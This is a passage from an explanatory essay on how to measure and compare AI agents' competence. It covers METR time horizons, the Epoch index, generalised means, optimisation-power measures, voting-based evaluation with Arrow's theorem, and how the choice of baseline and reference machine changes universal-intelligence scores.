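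Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this approach to whole benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI also uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Ho and colleagues found that the estimated abilities of AI models rose roughly in a straight line over time, although their method used no information about dates or computing power. They suggest that the scale could therefore help detect a sudden acceleration. A straight line on this scale doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in any other sense, because the scale's units depend on the shape of the curve and the benchmarks in the data.

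According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the index sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. Like Celsius, this is an interval scale, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ties its scale to something more familiar. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Testers first measure or estimate how long people take on each task. Then they run the model and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures, which amounts to assuming that

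odds of success = (h / t)^β.

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is an hour and β is 1, the model's odds of success on a 15-minute task are 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80% of the time, and on a four-hour task it succeeds 20% of the time. When β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model from two sections back, with the task as the model's opponent and h and t as their strengths.

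A horizon of an hour means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour. It does not mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. The 50% threshold is also a choice, and changing it can change which model ranks higher. Suppose that one model has a horizon of 80 minutes and a β of 1, and another has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 2. The first leads at 50%, but the second leads at 80%, because the longest tasks on which they succeed that often take people 20 and 30 minutes respectively. The comparison at 80% matters more to someone who plans to use a model without checking its work.

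*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats both METR's method and the Epoch index as forms of item response theory. The main difference is that METR bases task difficulty on how long people take, whereas Epoch estimates it from the models' results. Epoch can therefore combine many benchmarks that lack human times, but its index is harder to interpret. Earlier scales also tied ability scores to something outside the test, and the paper cites the Lexile scale for reading as an example. Critics have questioned METR's statistics and whether a horizon measured on software tasks means much in other fields.

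All these methods summarise an agent by one main number, which works best if different agents find the same tasks hard, but X and Y find different tasks hard. Under the formula with θ and b, an agent with more ability has a higher expected score on every task. So if Y has more ability than X, the model predicts that Y also does better in the maze, where X actually leads by 0.90 to 0.80. In the simplest version, where a is the same for all tasks and every agent takes every test, the abilities are in the same order as the plain averages (Y, Z, X). X's unusual strength in mazes shows up only as an error in the model's predictions.

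### Averaging uneven agents

Real agents often perform unevenly across tests. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) ranked Google's new model first on an index of nine tests, with a score of 59, although it came first in only four of them. It ranked behind models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot on a separate rating of office-style knowledge work.

How much unevenness costs an agent depends on the averaging rule. The generalised mean covers most of the usual rules in a single formula:

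M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + ... + x_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the power mean is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. It approaches the lowest score as p falls further and the highest as p rises. An agent with the same score on every task gets that score whatever p is, but for any other agent a lower p gives a lower result.

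| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Geometric mean | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Worst score | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Y and Z, which perform evenly across environments, score almost the same under the arithmetic and harmonic means, while X loses more than half its score under the harmonic mean. X catches up if the averaging rule gives more weight to high scores. It draws level with Z at p = 2 and overtakes Y when p is just under 5, which is well outside the usual range.

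Each of these rules has a practical use. If an agent will face one of the three tasks at random, and the scores measure how useful its work is, the arithmetic mean is its expected usefulness. If a job requires success in all three tasks, and the scores are independent probabilities of success, the product is the probability of finishing the job. Y would finish it 34% of the time, Z 15% and X less than 2%. The geometric mean always ranks agents in the same order as the product. The worst score is the right measure if an opponent can choose the task. The best score matters to someone who can use a different agent for each task and only wants to know whether X is worth having at all, or to someone who fears that a single dangerous ability would be enough to do harm.

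Another advantage of the geometric mean is that rescaling a task's scores doesn't change the ranking of agents. Doubling every agent's score on one task, for example, multiplies all their geometric means by the same factor. Two testers will therefore rank the agents in the same order even if one divides each task's scores by a human's score and the other divides by the best known agent's score. With the arithmetic mean, their rankings can easily differ. The testers still need to agree on what counts as zero, though, and a zero on any one task makes an agent's geometric mean zero.

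These choices affected a prominent estimate of how close AI has come to human-level general intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI systems on ten broad cognitive abilities and took the arithmetic mean, which gave GPT-5 58%. Fourati objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that this lets strong abilities compensate for weak ones. The paper recalculates the result with generalised means over a range of p, including negative values, and uses the area under the resulting curve as the overall score, which gives GPT-5 24%.

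Both calculations use the same ten scores. A system with 58% on every ability would get 58% from either, so the 34-point difference comes entirely from GPT-5's uneven scores. Fourati considers a system with severe gaps less general than its average suggests, because it can't combine its abilities reliably. This is plausible where abilities depend on one another, as when a long project requires both reasoning and memory. It is less convincing for independent abilities, since a model that is poor at recognising sounds may still be an excellent mathematician.

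A score that penalizes weakness also depends heavily on how accurately the tester measures an agent's weakest abilities. If X's result in the auction were 0.05 instead of 0.10, its arithmetic mean would fall by 4%, its geometric mean by 21% and its harmonic mean by 38%. Results near zero are often the least certain, because the agent may have misunderstood the task or the test may have been too hard to show what the agent could do.

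## Whether to count ranks or amounts

Anyone who averages the scores of X, Y and Z assumes that 0.10 in the auction is as bad as 0.10 in the maze. A tester who doubts this can keep only the agents' ranks in each environment. Ranks need no common scale, so they work even if one task is scored in seconds and another in dollars. But a narrow win then counts as much as a large one.

The same choice comes up within a single environment, where a tester can score an outcome by its rank in the agent's preference ordering or by its utility.

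### Uncertain outcomes

Ranks are enough within one environment as long as the outcome of each action is certain. In Armstrong's world of eight equally likely states, state 7 is worth 3 bits, state 6 is worth 2 and state 4 is worth 1. If an agent has an even chance of bringing about state 7 or state 4, the obvious rule is to average the bits, which gives 2, the same as bringing about state 6 for certain.

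Armstrong showed that this rule can't be right in general. If the utility of state 7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, the ranking doesn't change, so the bits don't either, but the gamble becomes far better than getting state 6 for certain. If the utility of state 6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, the bits still don't change, but getting state 6 for certain becomes far better than the gamble. No score that depends only on the ranking can be right in both cases.

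He tried two other rules. The first treats optimisation power like entropy and adds a bit for the uncertainty about which state will result. This gives the gamble 3 bits, the same as a certain state 7, although the gamble can't be as good. The second counts every possible gamble over the eight states as a separate outcome. A certain state 7 is then one of infinitely many outcomes, and a random draw has zero probability of matching it, so it gets infinitely many bits. If we still averaged bits, a 10^−1000 chance of state 7 with state 0 otherwise would also get infinitely many. A commenter replied that there was no reason to expect averaging to work here, and that we could count the gambles with at least as high an expected utility. This is a sensible fix, but it relies on utilities.

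mattmacdermott describes an attempt to build utilities into the count itself. Yudkowsky's formula asks how much of the default probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, where the default is what happens if the agent doesn't act. The new formula asks how much of the default expected utility comes from those outcomes, measured upwards from the worst one. With utilities from 0 to 7, state 7 accounts for 7/28 of the total and gets 2 bits instead of 3.

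The score now depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. If we add an impossible ninth state with a utility of minus a million, state 7 gets almost exactly 3 bits, because measured from so far down the other eight states are nearly equal in value. (The post says that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. In fact it moves the score back towards the ordinary count of bits.)

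### Six requirements

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then took a more systematic approach. In 2023 they wrote down what a measure of optimisation based on utilities should satisfy. Let p be the default probabilities of the outcomes, pₐ the probabilities if the agent takes action a, and u its utility function. They listed six formal requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly (continuity).
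- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it either.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with a higher expected utility scores higher (strict monotonicity).
- If an agent's outcome probabilities are a mixture of those of two actions, its score is the same mixture of their scores (convex-linearity).

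They also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", which meant above all that it shouldn't just restate expected utility.

Their Proposition 1 shows that the six formal requirements leave almost nothing else. For an agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, a measure satisfies them only if it has the form

OP(p, pₐ, u) = c × (expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p),

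where c is a positive number that may depend on p and u but not on the action.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which means that the score of an action is the average of some score v(x) over its possible outcomes x. By strict monotonicity, averages of v put all gambles in the same order as averages of u. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility, v must then be a rescaled and shifted version of u. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged must score zero, which fixes the shift and leaves only the scale c open. The score must stay the same if we multiply all utilities by ten, so c must then become a tenth as large.

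We could, for instance, divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Reaching state 6 with certainty would then score (6 − 3.5)/7, or 0.36. The normalised score for Atari games has the same form, but it takes random play as the default and divides by the human's lead over it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the result as moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six requirements, though they allowed that a subtle choice of c might yield one. This matters less to anyone who only wants to measure competence, since a normalised gain in utility is useful even if it offers no new insight.

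Yudkowsky's count, averaged over outcomes, satisfies only convex-linearity and the two requirements about rescaling. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that it fails strict monotonicity, using an example with three outcomes that have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and a default probability of 1/3 each. An agent that always gets a utility of 3 scores log2(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An agent with even chances of 0 and 4 scores higher, at half of log2 3, or 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2, which is below both the first agent's 3 and the default expected utility of 2.33.

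If the middle outcome had a utility of 1 instead of 3, the bits would be the same, but the gamble really would be better. Averaging the bits treats the three outcomes as worth 0, 0.58 and 1.58, whatever the agent thinks of them. So the count still uses amounts, but it takes them from the default probabilities instead of the agent's preferences.

### The smallest change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five requirements. The idea is that an action deserves credit only for the disturbance that was needed to achieve a result as good as its own. Among all the probability distributions p′ with at least as high an expected utility as pₐ, find the one closest to the default p. The score is the distance between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

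D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) log2(p(x)/p′(x)).

Suppose that a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, and an agent raises the chance of the good one to 75%. No smaller change does as well, so the score is

½ log2(0.5/0.75) + ½ log2(0.5/0.25) = −0.29 + 0.50 = 0.21 bits.

With three outcomes, the closest distribution can differ from the agent's own. For the agent that always gets the 3, the closest distribution that also averages 3 assigns probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. The agent scores 0.14 bits, because making the 3 certain changed the distribution more than necessary. When an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change that would return expected utility to its default. The gamble on 0 and 4 therefore scores −0.02 bits, so this measure puts the two agents in the right order.

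But it gives strange results near certainty. An agent that raises the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 99% gets 2.3 bits, and one that raises it to 99.9% gets 4.0 bits. If an agent makes the good outcome certain, the term for the bad outcome is ½ log2(0.5/0), so the score is infinite. An agent that makes the bad outcome certain gets only −1 bit.

These numbers also show how convex-linearity fails. A 75% chance is an even mixture of the default and certainty, so it should get half of certainty's score, but it gets 0.21 while certainty gets infinity. If we swap p and p′ in the divergence, certainty gets 1 bit, as in Yudkowsky's count, and a 75% chance gets 0.19. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention that other notions of disturbance are possible. A notion that keeps the score finite seems preferable for measuring competence, since an agent that always succeeds at an easy task shouldn't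 get an infinite score.

### The case for pure orderings

Alex Altair thinks that utilities don't belong in a measure of optimisation. In the comments on mattmacdermott's post, he defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering. An agent only needs utilities if it has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, like the gambles in Armstrong's example. Natural selection never makes such a choice, because mutations happen at random and some of the organisms die.

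This is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's ordering as a way to describe natural selection, but it doesn't help measure the competence of agents, because by Altair's own distinction, agents are the systems that need utilities.

A participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, argued in 2024 that pure orderings are too limited even for optimisation without uncertainty, because a system passes through many states over time. One system might reach the best state once and then decline, while another stays in middling states throughout. We can compare their highest, lowest or median ranks, but not their average ranks, since ranks aren't amounts. The highest rank favours the system that peaked, while the lowest favours the steady one. One reply was that only the final state matters, because it includes anything of lasting value about earlier states, such as a memory of them. A tester would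 still have to decide which state to treat as final.

The participant noted that converting ranks into bits removes some of these difficulties, because bits can be added over time and averaged over uncertain outcomes. But the optimiser is then just maximising a reward measured in bits, which makes it unclear what the ordering adds.

### Letting environments vote

Ranks are more attractive for comparing results across environments, where the amounts often have no common scale. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores on it, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. They call this Voting-as-Evaluation. The tester doesn't have to normalise scores, and can make a task more important by giving it more votes.

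In the example, Y beats X in two of the three environments and Z in all three, so Y wins under any voting rule that elects an agent who beats each of the others one-on-one. Bits and normalised scores rank the agents identically within each environment, so the vote is the same with either, even though X has the highest total of bits and Y the highest average score. In the vote, X's six-bit lead over Y in the maze counts the same as Y's two-bit lead over X in the auction.

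The voting rule matters even for these three agents. If agents are compared in pairs, Z comes second, because it beats X in two of the three environments. If only first places count, X comes second, because it wins the maze and Z wins nothing. The Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, ties X and Z. The tester still has to decide how much weight to give each environment. With two more mazes like the first, X would beat each rival in three of the five environments.

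Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the results of eight agents on 54 Atari games. Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several earlier improvements, won under every rule. The eight agents finished in a different order in every game, although most were variants of one algorithm, DQN. Only A3C changed its place relative to the others from rule to rule. It came second when only first places counted, and fourth or fifth under most other rules, because it won many games but did less well on the rest, a pattern that an average score would not have revealed.

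They also tried a rival method that puts the most weight on the tasks where the agents do worst. On raw scores, it would have put all its weight on the game Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000. This is an extreme example of what can happen when a method compares amounts measured on different scales.

In a comparison of 25 language models on eight practical tasks, the overall scores of two older models, text-davinci-002 and text-bison-001, differed by only 0.07, but the vote placed text-davinci-002 clearly higher because it did better on more tasks. Whether the higher ranking reflects a real difference or an error depends on the margins on each task. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose useful information by ignoring amounts.

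A prediction test is more informative, because it doesn't assume that either ranks or amounts are correct. Lanctot and colleagues took 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game, and treated each game as a vote on its players. They repeatedly split the games, using about 28,000 to rank the players and the other 3,000 to check the ranking. Three of the voting methods predicted the order of finish significantly better than Elo, but the Borda count did significantly worse. Elo also reduces each game to wins and losses, so the result is better evidence about which rule to use with ranks than about whether to use ranks.

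Lanctot and colleagues later compared votes with averages in the 2026 study that found Elo reliable in practice. Ranking agents by their plain average scores was among the best methods on synthetic data and the worst on Atari games, even with every game's scores rescaled to 0 to 100. On a scale where 0 is a perfect order and 1 a complete reversal, the average error in ordering all eight Atari agents was about 0.26 for plain averages and 0.01 for the best method, which is based on ranks.

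Both results probably depend heavily on how Lanctot and colleagues set up the comparison. In the synthetic data, every task's average scores came from the same 0-to-100 scale, which suits averaging. The Atari data had no independently known correct order, so they used as the standard the order that disagrees least with the rankings in the 57 games. A method that counts amounts could do badly by this standard simply because it measures something else.

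### Arrow's theorem

Any method that uses only ranks faces a limit that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Suppose there are at least three agents and a finite number of environments, at least two, and we want a rule that turns every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every environment ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking (unanimity).
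- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each environment ranks those two, not on where other agents come (independence).
- No single environment always decides the result (no dictator).

Majority voting can fail to produce an overall ranking, and *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real results from 23 language models on tests in 57 subjects. The paper treated measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters, but the same mathematics applies when the voters are environments. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore wins one majority vote and loses another, so the votes give no overall ranking. The paper found such cases in 51 of the 57 subjects.

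Averaging the ranks always gives an overall ranking, but it violates independence, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus came third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 came fifth. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

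Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, but real rankings are not arbitrary. Majority voting always gives a consistent ranking if there is an odd number of measures and we can arrange the models in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues tested many combinations of models and measures, and majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. So the theorem matters most when the measures capture different qualities, which is also when it is hardest to agree on a common scale.

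Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking first for a consistent majority ranking. If there is none, the tester can look for a model that beats every other model. If there is no such model either, the tester can report a shortlist in which each model beats every model outside it. In another collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking and a further 21 had a model that beat every other.

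The theorem covers only rules that use nothing but ranks, so a rule that uses amounts can avoid it. A plain average of scores satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. But independence requires a scale that doesn't depend on which agents take part. If a tester rescales each game between the worst and best agents' scores, as in the Atari experiment, a new agent can change the scale and reverse the order of two others.

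### Infinitely many environments

Arrow's theorem also requires a finite number of voters, but Legg and Hutter's framework has infinitely many environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) uses this difference to compare agents by votes alone. It considers deterministic agents and environments, and lets an infinite list of environments vote on whether agent A is more intelligent than agent B, less intelligent or equally intelligent.

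The result depends on which sets of environments are winning blocs, large enough to settle a comparison. Alexander applies a 1972 theorem by Kirman and Sondermann, which says that if a rule satisfies unanimity and independence, its winning blocs form an ultrafilter. This means that:

- the empty set is not a winning bloc;
- a set that contains a winning bloc is also one;
- the overlap of two winning blocs is one too;
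- for any set of environments, either it or the set of all the others is one.

Every ultrafilter also corresponds to at least one such rule.

The condition on overlaps prevents cycles. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C wherever the two overlap, and the overlap is also a winning bloc. Two majorities, however, can overlap in less than a majority. In the formal logic example, the majority for GPT-4 over Qwen1.5 and the majority for Qwen1.5 over GPT-3.5 share only accuracy, which is one voter out of three.

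With finitely many environments, the same condition produces a dictator. The overlap of all the winning blocs is itself a winning bloc. It can't contain two environments, because either one of them alone or everything except that one would have to be a winning bloc, which would make the overlap smaller. So a single environment decides everything. Alexander shows that this is a poor measure of intelligence, because for any agent in any one such environment, there is another agent that ignores all observations, repeats the same sequence of actions and gets the same reward.

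With infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters have no dictator. Mathematicians have proved that these "free" ultrafilters exist but that nobody can specify one explicitly, so Alexander's comparison is purely theoretical. He also notes that his derivation may miss other solutions, because the votes on different pairs of agents are linked in ways the voting theorems don't assume. He expects any such solutions to be hard to find.

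His rule gives an agent the same credit whether it earns 10,000 more reward than its rival in an environment or only 0.00001 more. He defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large. This is a good argument against comparing raw rewards, but not against comparing rewards that a tester has put on a common scale.

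A better argument for ranks is that Alexander can use them to prove a theorem about teams. Suppose a team of A and B acts as A if its first observation is an even number and as B if that number is odd. If A is more intelligent than A′, and B is more intelligent than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′. The theorem can fail if intelligence is measured by average score. In an invented example, the first observation is even in half the environments and odd in the other half. A scores 0.4 in the even ones and 0.9 in the odd ones, B does the reverse, and A′ and B′ score 0.5 everywhere. A and B each average 0.65, but their team uses each of them only where it scores 0.4, so the team averages 0.4 while the team of A′ and B′ averages 0.5.

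The theorem holds because an ultrafilter treats either the even or the odd environments as a winning bloc and gives no weight to the others. A team of this kind is therefore always exactly as intelligent as one of its members, however badly the other performs. A free ultrafilter also gives no weight to any finite set of environments, so no finite number of tests could show which of two agents is more intelligent.

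## How far the choice of baseline and environment weights decides the result

After deciding whether to count ranks or amounts, a tester still has to choose a baseline to compare each result with and a weight for each environment. If reasonable testers can choose differently and get different winners, then the claim "X is more competent than Y" depends partly on the tester's choices.

### What would have happened without the agent

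Suppose an agent has to print a whole number, zero or above, and prefers smaller numbers. It prints 0, the best possible result. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are 10^10 possible outputs, so printing 0 counts as about 33 bits of optimisation power. With room for twenty digits, it counts as about 66 bits. The agent does the same easy thing on both printers, but the second can print many more numbers that are worse than 0.

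The choice of printer has little effect on comparisons between agents on the same task. A second agent that prints 9 scores 3.3 bits lower than the first with either printer, because the longer numbers are worse than both results and so add the same 33 bits to each. The choice leads to errors only if someone compares agents on different tasks or reads the bits as an absolute amount of power.

A change of baseline is more serious when it alters how rare the good results are relative to one another. In the running example, X, Y and Z get 10, 4 and 2 bits in the maze because the tester compares them with random policies. Suppose the tester instead draws from policies that already head for the exit. The share of these that do at least as well is one in 16 for X, one in four for Y and one in two for Z, so their maze scores fall to 4, 2 and 1 bits.

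| Total bits | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policies in the maze | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Policies that head for the exit | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Y ranks first under the second baseline. Y leads X by four bits over the other two tasks combined, so X ranks above Y only if its maze result is more than 16 times as rare as Y's. X's maze result is 64 times as rare under the first baseline, but only four times as rare under the second.

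Both baselines are reasonable. The second gives no credit for what seems obvious, and Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that people tend to judge solutions this way. Someone choosing between two maze programs may well prefer the second baseline, since every program on the market can find its way towards an exit.

Abram Demski thinks that building any such baseline is rather artificial. *Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) takes up Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but can predict that they will get there. To measure the friend's optimisation power, we imagine the friend turning at random at every junction. The visitor, however, expects turns that look random but still lead to the airport, because the friend knows the way. Under that expectation, arriving is hardly improbable,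 so the friend would get almost no bits.

So the visitor has to forget that the friend is a capable agent while keeping every other belief about the city and the car. Demski agrees that we often know how to do this, but suspects that a general procedure would need a built-in way to detect agents. If so, we could use the measure to confirm that something is an agent, but not to find agents.

A commenter on the post replied that people do this all the time. The commenter judges a friend's competence by comparing what the friend does with what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski accepted this but doubted that it has a satisfying mathematical version. The commenter also suggested comparing what happened with an average over everything the whole system could have done, which avoids having to remove the agent. But this average needs weights too, and the commenter concluded that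 optimisation is only meaningful relative to some other expectation.

Demski's objection is a bigger problem for finding agents than for comparing them, because a tester already knows where the agent is and can put another policy in its place. The tester still has to choose that policy, and even "random" is ambiguous, because it depends on which actions the policy chooses among. Another commenter pointed out that someone trying to pick up an object for a child would do much worse if they had to set joint angles or time the signals to individual nerves. A baseline that chooses at random between "pick up the cup", "push it" and "leave it" succeeds a third of the time, so picking up the cup is worth 1.6 bits. Random nerve signals would almost never pick up the cup, so against that baseline the same act would be worth far more.

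### Why equal weights fail

Universal intelligence adds up rewards, so it doesn't need a baseline, but it does need weights for the environments. The weights can't all be equal, even though that seems neutral, because every search method would then be equally good. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a searcher wants to find a 1 in as few tries as possible. If all eight possible arrangements count equally, then whatever the searcher has already seen, any unopened box contains a 1 in half of the remaining arrangements. So no order of opening the boxes does better than another on average. Always starting with the left box helps when it contains a 1, but losses in the other arrangements exactly offset that gain.

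The theorem assumes that a searcher never tries the same option twice, but agents often repeat actions. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) therefore proves a version for agents. Its environments are machines with finitely many internal states that never return to an earlier state. For every machine that gives a reward of 0 for some action in some state, there is another that gives a reward of 1 there and is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell the two apart before it gets the reward, and it never comes back to that state to use what it has learned. If all machines of the same size count equally, each reward is as likely to be 1 as 0, so every agent averages 0.5, even one that acts at random.

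Hibbard notes that the ban on repeated states also holds in the physical universe, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. With equal weights, an agent can't rely on this resemblance, since for every environment in which the future is like the past, there are others in which it isn't. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to give more weight to environments in which an agent can predict the future from the past.

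Simplicity is an obvious basis for weighting environments, since short programs tend to produce patterns that an agent can learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a universal bias towards simplicity lets an algorithm succeed in all interesting problem domains. They support this with a classification method that, under what they consider reasonable assumptions, does well on every problem with enough structure for a program to compress. Even so, every useful measure favours some environments over others, and which ones count as simple depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

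### Choosing the machine

The reference machine is the language that defines simplicity. Any such machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for an environment by at most the translator's length. Hibbard writes that Legg and Hutter took this to mean that we can simply pick a machine, although they cautioned that the choice could affect how agents compare. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) still called the measure "formal, objective".

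For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine does little harm. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that changing a universal predictor's machine adds only a limited number of errors, which hardly matter over a long enough sequence. A weighted average across environments has no long run over which the effect of the choice can fade, and a ten-bit difference in program length changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

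Much smaller differences are enough to change the ranking in the example. Suppose that in one language the programs for the maze, the auction and the foraging task are 2, 6 and 7 bits long. The maze then has 32/35 of the weight, and the weighted averages are 0.83 for X, 0.79 for Y and 0.51 for Z. If the lengths in another language are 7, 2 and 6 bits, the averages are 0.13 for X, 0.70 for Y and 0.59 for Z. X falls from first place to last, although no program's length has changed by more than five bits.

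Hibbard showed that the choice of machine can make nearly the whole score depend on any one environment. In one such machine, the one-digit program "1" runs the chosen environment, a program that starts with ten zeros runs whatever follows them as an ordinary machine would, and all other programs do nothing. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/1,024. If the chosen environment is chess against a fixed opponent, even Deep Blue would score close to the maximum.

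The same method can put another agent above AIXI, which has the highest possible score on its own machine. Hibbard lists everything AIXI might do in its first n steps and builds an environment that gives AIXI no reward in any of those steps and the other agent full reward in all of them. If most of the reward that counts falls within those steps, the other agent scores higher on a machine that gives this environment a high weight. An AIXI built for the new machine would still have the highest score there.

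Leike and Hutter went further in 2015 and proved that scores can approach either extreme. Their proofs use two environments, heaven, which always gives a reward of 1, and hell, which always gives 0. To make AIXI fail, they construct an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. If the machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

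They also proved that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score as close as we like to the maximum. The machine this time gives a heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but sends it to hell the first time it does anything else. An AIXI built for this machine follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that it could safely do something else, because everything it sees while following the policy fits this environment as well as the normal ones. If the policy guesses only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, this AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random.

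For agents with a fixed, finite lifetime, it is possible to choose a machine that gives every agent the same score. Each of its programs starts with a string of digits that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All the strings have equal weight, so every action has the same expected result. Hibbard wondered in 2008 whether someone could construct such a machine.

Leike and Hutter call the intelligence measure "entirely subjective" without a natural machine, even though Hutter helped invent it. Their proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that the machines people would choose in good faith give very different results. Legg and Veness's stable rankings don't settle that question, since they used only one language.

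### Narrowing the choice

One way to exclude rigged machines is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the length of these translators for their own bad machines. Running the machine that favours a given policy on an ordinary one takes about as many extra bits as describing that policy, so the rule excludes machines built around elaborate policies but is much less effective against those built around simple ones, such as doing nothing. In the other direction, a machine that makes AIXI obey the policy whenever the expected reward is above 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. Leike and Hutter also point out that the rule just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

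In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He imagined moving at random from one machine to another, with a higher chance of moving to machines that take less translation, and looked for the long-run share of time spent on each. These shares could have served as a neutral weighting of the machines, but no stable set of shares exists.

Hibbard's more practical proposal is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language and set both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few tiny programs from deciding the score. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as programs get longer, and harder environments can count for more. Hibbard sees an argument for weighting them this way, because Occam's razor is a reason to favor short programs as answers, but the programs in an intelligence test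 are the questions, and longer ones are usually harder.

Hibbard would also use numbers for observations and actions, because people describe the physical world largely with numbers, and an agent can notice that 4.9 is close to 5. This deliberately tilts the test towards environments like ours. Hibbard argues that our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in the physical world, so the weights should be judged by how well they reflect that world. Choosing weights then means making a claim about which environments agents will meet, rather than about which language is natural, and people can dispute that claim with evidence.

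Testers can also restrict the kinds of environment, because the threat of hell works only if a mistake can be permanent. Leike and Hutter mention one class of environments without this threat, in which the agent can always get back to any situation and the distant future never stops mattering. There, an agent that plans optimally by its starting weights eventually does as well as possible. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test also excludes heaven and hell, because it requires the agent's actions to keep affecting its rewards. These restrictions have a drawback, since avoiding irreversible mistakes is part of what most people mean by competence. They also don't fix the weights of the remaining environments. The maze, the auction and the foraging task could all satisfy the restrictions, and X's place would still depend on the lengths of the three programs.

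### Human baselines as hidden weights

The tester sets the weights openly on a chosen suite, and most people would notice if one game counted 32 times as much as another. Normalised scores can hide a similar effect. When a tester divides the scores on a task by the difference between a human's score and a random agent's, the gap between any two agents is divided by the same amount. If the human's lead over random play were twice as large, that task would have half as much influence on the average.

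Suppose the tester in the example normalised the scores against ordinary people, then switched to experts. In the maze the experts do no better, but in the other two tasks they score twice as far above random play. All the auction and foraging scores are halved. X and Z now tie at 0.35, where Z used to lead by 0.53 to 0.40, although neither agent has changed. Y still leads with 0.48. (Under a geometric mean, the ranking would not change.)

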